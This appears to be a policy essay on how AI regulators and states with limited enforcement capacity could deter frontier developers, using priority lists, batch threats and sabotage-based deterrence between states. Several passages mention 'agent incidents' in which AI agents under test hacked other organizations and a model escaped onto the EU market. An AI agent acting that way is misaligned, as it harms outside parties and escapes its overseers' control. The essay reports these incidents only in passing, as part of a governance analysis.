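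The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Consumer law also doesn't fit the agent incidents well, because the clearest victims were other organizations rather than people who had bought the developers' products. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. Records of misleading safety claims might give the agency an easier case. It may also have to hire new experts before bringing such a case, as it did for its privacy cases against large companies.

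President Trump created a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. On 9 October it told AI companies that they had a national security obligation to report security incidents and repair the damage, but it named no penalty for companies that refuse. A week later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". But according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, and it has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. Unless it can penalize companies that refuse, its demand for reports is close to what Kleiman would call a bluff.

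The federal government can act faster by restricting exports, which can hurt a developer immediately, without a long investigation or a trial. Dagens PS reports that US export restrictions had already stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But an export restriction only controls where a model may go, so it doesn't regulate how carefully the developer tests it.

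State attorneys general have more legal options. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. According to CBS News, Bonta's suit relies on older laws that cover any business, which lets him seek changes to how OpenAI runs its tests. States can also share work, as the coalition of 15 did when it demanded answers from OpenAI in August (City & State PA, 2026).

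Besides the agent incidents, Bonta's office has been investigating sexual images that people made with xAI's Grok model, and is preparing to enforce new laws on chatbots and toys for children, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A long trial against OpenAI would leave the office fewer lawyers for its other work.

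### How many developers a rule would have to reach

The number of developers depends on which companies the rule covers. Six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Nvidia mainly sells chips, while the other five are known chiefly for building or owning leading models. Adding DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers that the AI Office also supervises, brings the total to seven.

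A rule that also covered the companies close behind them would apply to perhaps a dozen. Bonta's office wrote to 12 of the top AI companies last year about how their chatbots treated children, though it didn't choose them by how advanced their models were. A rule for every general-purpose model would apply to several dozen companies. The AI Office found more than 30 that hadn't published summaries of their training data, a count that excludes the companies that had.

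These numbers matter a great deal for a small enforcer. Suppose the AI Office can run four cases at once. If two of seven frontier developers refuse to comply whatever the threat, the office can pursue both and still have two cases left to threaten the other five. But if it oversees 40 companies and a fifth of them will never comply, an office working down a list would use up its four cases by around the twentieth name, and the remaining companies could expect to escape enforcement.

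A rule that applies to any model above a fixed level of capability covers more companies each year as followers catch up with the leaders. Some of these followers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model, but the developer can't retrieve the copies that people already have, so an enforcer has to make its threat before the release. A developer with few customers or assets in Europe may also have little to lose from a fine, which would make it part of the undeterrable share.

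### Capacity, law and political will

If a developer put a powerful model on the European market without assessing its risks, the AI Office would have a clear rule to enforce. It probably has enough people to enforce that rule against one developer, but it would not have enough if seven broke it at once. An order of priority could help here because the obstacle is capacity.

The agent incidents are harder, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover what happened. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico disagrees, saying that the Act doesn't apply during the test but does once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Hardwareluxx, the exemption also doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions. It may protect OpenAI less, too, because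 one of the two models involved had already been released. If the lawyers are right, the office couldn't punish even one developer for a similar escape, no matter how many people it hired.

There is more evidence of the Commission's political will than its critics suggest. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and the Trump administration reacted angrily. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warns that Washington may treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business. The Commission has kept asking questions anyway. It hasn't yet shown that it will order a leading American developer to withdraw a model, which would be a much harder threat to carry out.

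Supporters of stricter enforcement disagree about where to direct it. In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups and researchers ask the Commission to verify what developers say about themselves and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization, warns in Dagens PS against spending all the office's resources on cyberattacks and loss of control because those make headlines. The office has 36 people, which is too few to meet both demands.

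A shortage of staff can reflect a lack of political will. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the EU chose how many people to hire and what to pay them. Concentrating enforcement lets an enforcer do more with the staff it has, but it could also give governments an excuse not to provide more.

Unclear law and a lack of political will limit federal enforcement in the United States more than capacity does. The FTC has to fit the incidents into consumer law, and the task force has named no penalty. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and last year he signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. A hundred more investigators would change little without a clear rule to enforce. This could change after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Concerns about AI and data centres contributed to their win, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from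 the Financial Times. But Trump could still veto any law they passed.

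## Ordering and announcing enforcement among AI developers

If seven developers put unassessed models on the European market at once, the AI Office would have to pursue some before others, and it could decide the order beforehand and publish it. No published work seems to propose this for AI developers, either as a priority list or as dynamic concentration. The nearest suggestion may be in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, which recommends priority lists for organizations where corruption or harassment is so common that firing everyone responsible would cripple them. A government that relies on a handful of AI companies is in a similar position, because it can't shut them all down either. The case for ordering enforcement among developers is an inference from evidence about taxpayers, gangs and polluters, and nobody has tested it.

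### What to announce

A priority list needs a violation that outsiders can verify, such as releasing a model above a stated size before an outside tester has filed a report. Outsiders can easily check whether the report exists. A ban on "dangerous" models would not meet this requirement, because experts could argue for months about whether a model was dangerous. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that regulators can aim their investigations better if they know who is using large amounts of computing power. They could also cut off a violator's supply of computing power as a penalty. The paper describes enforcement built into the chips themselves as highly speculative, so for now people would have to cut off the supply.

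The first group should be no larger than the enforcer's capacity, so an AI Office that can run four cases at once should start with at most four developers. Threatening all seven would be a bluff unless the office had good reason to expect at least three to comply.

Each developer in the group also needs a deadline and a clear way to comply. In Lima, deadlines that were too short wasted capacity on people who would have paid given more time. Similarly, if outside testing takes eight weeks, a four-week deadline would turn willing developers into violators.

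The punishment has to follow soon after the deadline, which is difficult if it depends on a court. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company collecting data from LinkedIn's site. A court took more than five years to uphold LinkedIn's restrictions. A developer could release several generations of models in that time. The threat would be more believable if the enforcer could act first, for example by suspending sales of the model, and let the courts review the decision afterwards.

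### Twelve developers and three punishments

Suppose a rule covers 12 developers and the enforcer can punish three of them in a year. Each developer's gain from breaking the rule is 40 percent of the penalty. Each also has a one-in-four chance of being impossible to deter, perhaps because it has no assets the enforcer can reach, and nobody knows in advance which developers these are.

Under random enforcement, if all 12 violate, each faces a 25 percent risk of punishment. That is less than the 40 percent needed to deter them, so they keep violating.

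Now suppose the enforcer publishes the order in which it will punish violators. The first three developers are certain to be punished if they violate, so they comply if they can. If the fourth violates, it escapes punishment only if all three ahead of it are undeterrable, which has a 1 in 64 chance. If the last developer violates, it is punished if no more than two of the 11 ahead of it also violate. The chances of zero, one and two violations among those 11 are 0.042, 0.155 and 0.258, which add up to about 0.46, so even the last developer is better off complying.

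| Place on the list | Risk if it violates | Risk if the first two places go to certain holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 56% |
| 6 | 90% | 42% |
| 7 | 83% | 32% |
| 8 | 76% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% |
| 11 | 53% | 0% |
| 12 | 46% | 0% |

On average, nine developers comply and three don't. The last developer in the order is only narrowly deterred. If violating were worth half the penalty instead of 40 percent of it, that developer would violate, while the eleventh, which faces a 53 percent risk of being penalized, would still comply. The outcome also depends on what the developers believe about each other. If they thought that each rival had a 30 percent chance of being undeterrable, the last two would both violate.

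Two state-backed developers that are sure to defy the threat would weaken deterrence far more if they were at the top of the list. They would use up two of the three punishments, leaving one for the other ten developers. The sixth developer would still comply, but the seventh would violate because its risk of punishment would be only 32 percent. If nobody ahead of the seventh had used up the last punishment, the seventh would, so everyone behind it would be safe from punishment. The threat would be effective only for the third through sixth developers, and on average three of them would comply.

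If the enforcer moved the two holdouts to the bottom, the other ten would all face a risk of at least 60 percent. On average, seven or eight of them would comply, and slightly more than half the time the enforcer would have a punishment left for at least one holdout. But the holdouts might be the most dangerous developers on the list.

A larger penalty would also help. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* finds that in a very large population, raising the penalty barely changes how far down the list people comply, because those below a certain point face almost no risk. With 12 developers, luck matters more and the risk falls gradually down the list. If the penalty doubled and the two holdouts stayed at the top of the list, the seventh and eighth developers would comply too.

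### What to tell developers lower down

The enforcer could threaten developers in batches, as Kapon and colleagues propose, instead of publishing the whole order. It would start with three and never name more than it could still punish. But if three developers refused early on, punishing them would use up the enforcer's capacity, and it could no longer threaten the rest.

In the example, naming developers in batches gets an average of about 7.3 to comply, compared with nine for the published list. The list does better because developers near the bottom have to decide before they know how many ahead of them have refused. This advantage disappears when violating is worth more. If it is worth 70 percent of the penalty, only the first eight developers on the list face an effective threat and an average of six comply, while batches still get about 7.3.

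Batches would probably be the safer way to enforce rules on AI developers. A company that expects to win a large market by releasing a model early may gain about as much from a violation as the penalty would take away, and the enforcer can't measure that gain precisely. People in the online tax game also complied more when they were told that their turn had come than when they had to work it out. The main drawback is time, since 12 developers would take at least four rounds.

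The enforcer would find it hard to keep developers low on the list unsure of their rank, because a dozen companies whose lawyers read the same announcements could guess much of the order. It could instead tell these developers that anyone who violates while waiting may move to the front, as Lima told its middle group of taxpayers.

Several enforcers would also do better to share one list. Suppose three enforcers could each punish one developer, and each had a separate list of four. The last developer on each list would face a 42 percent risk of punishment, just enough to deter it. If violating were instead worth half the penalty, all three of those developers would violate, whereas only one developer would violate under a shared list. Separate lists might still work faster, because the three enforcers could set their deadlines at the same time.

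### Whom to put first

Starting with the most capable developer makes sense if the others are racing mainly to keep up with it. Once the leader complies, the others have less to gain by violating, just as a gang member has less need of a gun once his enemies have put theirs away. But the leader may have the best lawyers and the most political support, and if it refuses to comply, the enforcer could spend most of its capacity on one case.

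Capability is also hard to measure. David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay about sabotage between states, that developers themselves struggle to predict what a model will be able to do. Its abilities can also improve after training, when developers fine-tune it or connect it to other software. Ranking developers by size would be easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law would give the enforcer a short list of companies to rank, while a law about models might force it to redo the ranking after every release.

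Alternatively, the enforcer could promise to punish whichever developer breaks the rule next, as Boston did with gangs. Chassang and his co-authors admire this approach because it ranks gangs by when they kill, which everyone can see. The enforcer doesn't have to name anyone in advance, and new developers are covered automatically. The

promise needs a start date so that old violations don't use up the enforcer's capacity.

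This rule's weakness is that developers can wait for others to violate first. In the example, there is a 61 percent chance that at least three of the 12 developers are undeterrable. Once those three had violated, the enforcer would be fully occupied, and the rest could violate at no risk until it was free again. An enforcer could reduce this problem by pursuing whoever violates next and using a published list to choose among violators only when there are more than it can handle.

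Ranking by harm is the easiest rule to defend in public, and it puts the greatest danger first. But the enforcer often can't know how harmful a model is until after its release. If it judges by reported incidents, it also gives developers a reason to report fewer of them. It might be fairer to rank each type of violation by the harm it could cause, and the enforcer could set out that ranking before anyone committed a violation. Releasing a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would rank above publishing a training-data summary late.

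Putting the developers most likely to comply at the front of the order raises the average number that comply in the example from three to seven or eight. But it would probably look unfair, because cooperative companies would come first and stubborn ones would be left alone. For misconduct in organizations, *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* suggests a compromise of starting with the worst offenders among those likely to accept an offer. For AI, that would mean starting with a large developer that has a lot to lose in the enforcer's market. Developers that are certain to hold out would need a different approach, such as cutting off their supply of chips.

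### Threats between states

States that want to restrain one another's AI projects have no court or regulator above them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that they rely on the threat of sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper warns that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to giving a state such control, and each state would hold back because it expected them to. The attacks would escalate from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres.

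Under this proposal, any rival may act, and nobody ranks the projects in advance. This is in effect Boston's rule, since the response falls on whoever crosses the line next. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without people. The proposal handles terrorists and other rogue actors separately, by keeping advanced chips away from them instead of threatening them, which is sensible for violators who can't be deterred.

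Some of the objections concern the number of targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Even watching so many places would be difficult. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with many sites.

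Abecassis compares attacking AI chips with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. AI chips would be harder to attack all at once, because they vary in design and belong to many organizations, which could switch off the power when they noticed an attack. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

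An order of priority could solve part of this problem. A state that could stop one project but not ten could announce which it would attack first. It also wouldn't have to threaten hundreds of data centres if only a few could run the project that crossed the line. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. It also argues that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (Wildeford and Delaney) argues that destroying a few sites probably wouldn't be enough, because the owners could move the training elsewhere and rebuild.

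Most of the objections would apply even if there were only one project to stop. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 policy document in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If fear of that response would keep China from attacking even one American project, China gains nothing by announcing which one it would attack first, because announcing an order makes up for limited capacity, not for unwillingness to attack.

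The line may also be too vague. AI companies already use AI to help with research, and they could increase its role in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that some people expect an intelligence recursion to move too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that a deterrent needs a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Vague threats can therefore coexist with restraint, but potential attackers may have held back for other reasons.

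Another difficulty is that the danger may depend on how far ahead a state is, not on a fixed threshold at which it becomes dominant. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. If so, a state could cross the line without changing anything it was doing, because its rival had fallen behind.

A threat only to end the project is also weak compared with what a state might hope to gain. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and success would be worth 50 times as much. If sabotage destroys the project, the state loses only the $100 billion. Going ahead still pays on average unless sabotage has at least a 98 percent chance of working. In the tipping model, by contrast, the penalty is larger than the gain.

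Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr, raised the related objection that a state would lose about as much by stopping voluntarily as by having its project sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. This defends the threat as a way to slow a rival down, which is a smaller benefit than the one described in the original proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a state expecting such a strong response wouldn't be determined to continue regardless of the consequences.

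Critics and supporters disagree about whether states should make their AI projects harder to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead wants the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller recommend the same in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify an attack, and suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

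The dispute suggests that a violator must expect to be safe if it complies, a requirement that regulators can usually take for granted. A tax office doesn't compete with taxpayers, but a state that stops its AI project can't be sure that the state threatening it will stop too instead of overtaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem from the leading state's side. The leader signals its intentions, its rival decides whether to attack, and the leader then chooses whether to exploit its advantage. A state with a priority list would therefore have to put its own projects under the same rule, or its rivals would have little reason to comply.

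Abecassis thinks threats could work better if the line were drawn earlier, such as at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily than automated research, and an attack could do more to prevent progress. But an earlier line would also delay useful AI. He points out that the original proposal is partly circular too, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry it out.

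### Harm that nobody can undo

Lima could leave most of its tax debtors alone for weeks because each unpaid bill did little harm and the city could still collect it later, but a single AI violation might do serious and permanent harm. In the example of the 12 developers, even if the list works perfectly, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is undeterrable and violates. A priority list can reduce the number of violations, but it is unsuitable when even one would be catastrophic.

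The best response is to set the rule well before the point of harm. If developers have to give notice before a large training run, one that fails to do so breaks the rule before it has harmed anyone, and the enforcer still has time to cut off its computing power. The enforcer relies on deterrence first and physical prevention if that fails. This approach works less well for dangers that appear suddenly or in models small enough to train unnoticed.

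Open-weight models raise the same problem once people have downloaded them. *The Law of Stop* explains that when a dangerous capability already exists, the law can order its owner to destroy it or forbid people to use it. Compliance with either order is hard to verify, and a court may lack the access or expertise to check. An agency that supervised a developer continuously could do better, but only until the copies spread. To gain time before a release, the enforcer could require developers to give notice and then wait, which would make early release a violation in itself.

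### Developers that hurry or hide

A developer low on the list may rush to release a model before its turn comes. Taxpayers in Lima had no similar incentive, since they already owed the money, but an AI developer could gain customers while it waits and keep them afterwards.

The enforcer could reserve one of its three punishments for anyone who hurries. If violating is worth 40 percent of the penalty, this deters one developer from hurrying, or even two, since each of the two would face a 50 percent risk. If three hurry, the risk drops to 33 percent and the reserved punishment no longer deters them. It would be better to make hurrying less profitable, for example by requiring developers to withdraw any model they released while waiting. The rule would have to apply to every developer from the first day, and a developer's place in the order would determine only when the enforcer acted.

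Developers could also hide their work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, finds that detecting hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limit on computing power falls. The limit would have to fall because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips. Hardware is also improving, so the same computing power fits into smaller buildings, and new training methods can spread the work across many sites.

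An enforcer could publish its order for known violations while keeping its searches for hidden ones unpredictable, as a tax office could. It could also punish hiding a violation more severely than the violation itself, so that a developer would be better off disclosing a large project. But these measures work only while the enforcer has a reasonable chance of finding hidden projects. If *How to Catch a GPU* is right about the trend, a priority list is more promising in the next few years than later.

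Arnold, in AI Frontiers, warns of the opposite mistake, seeing a violation that isn't there. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and think it is trying to build superintelligence. A regulator can correct such a mistake when the accused developer replies. For states threatening sabotage, the mistake could start a war, so they have a much stronger reason to choose a line that both sides can check.

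### Retaliation and national champions

A taxpayer can do little to retaliate when the city garnishes their bank account, but a large AI developer can sue, withdraw its products or ask its government to threaten tariffs. A nuclear-armed state can do far more damage. Punishing the first developer on the list may therefore leave the enforcer unable to punish the second. Treisman thought that giving way early could be sensible in this situation.

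The enforcer can reduce this problem by choosing penalties that are easy to impose and hard to retaliate against. Refusing to sell a developer more chips, for example, is less provocative than attacking its data centres. Several governments could also impose a penalty together, so that the developer's home state couldn't easily single one out for retaliation. If a target could still retaliate too strongly, the enforcer would do better to leave it until later than to threaten it and back down.

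Leaving a developer until later could look like favouritism, however, especially if it is the enforcer's own national champion. An American list that started with Chinese developers, or a European one that started with American developers, might seem designed to help companies at home. Developers that saw it this way might comply less willingly, and their governments would be more likely to support them. Boston's experience with focused deterrence suggests that an enforcer needs some public trust before it can single people out.

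The enforcer could answer the charge by publishing the ranking rule before it knew which companies the rule would put first. It could break ties by drawing lots in public. It could also let an independent body apply the rule, or promise to pursue whoever violates next, without naming any company. None of this would satisfy a company that believed the rule itself was biased. A size threshold just above Europe's largest developer, for example, would look suspicious however carefully the enforcer applied it. The most convincing evidence of fairness would be a domestic developer ranked near the top of the list and punished if it refused to comply.
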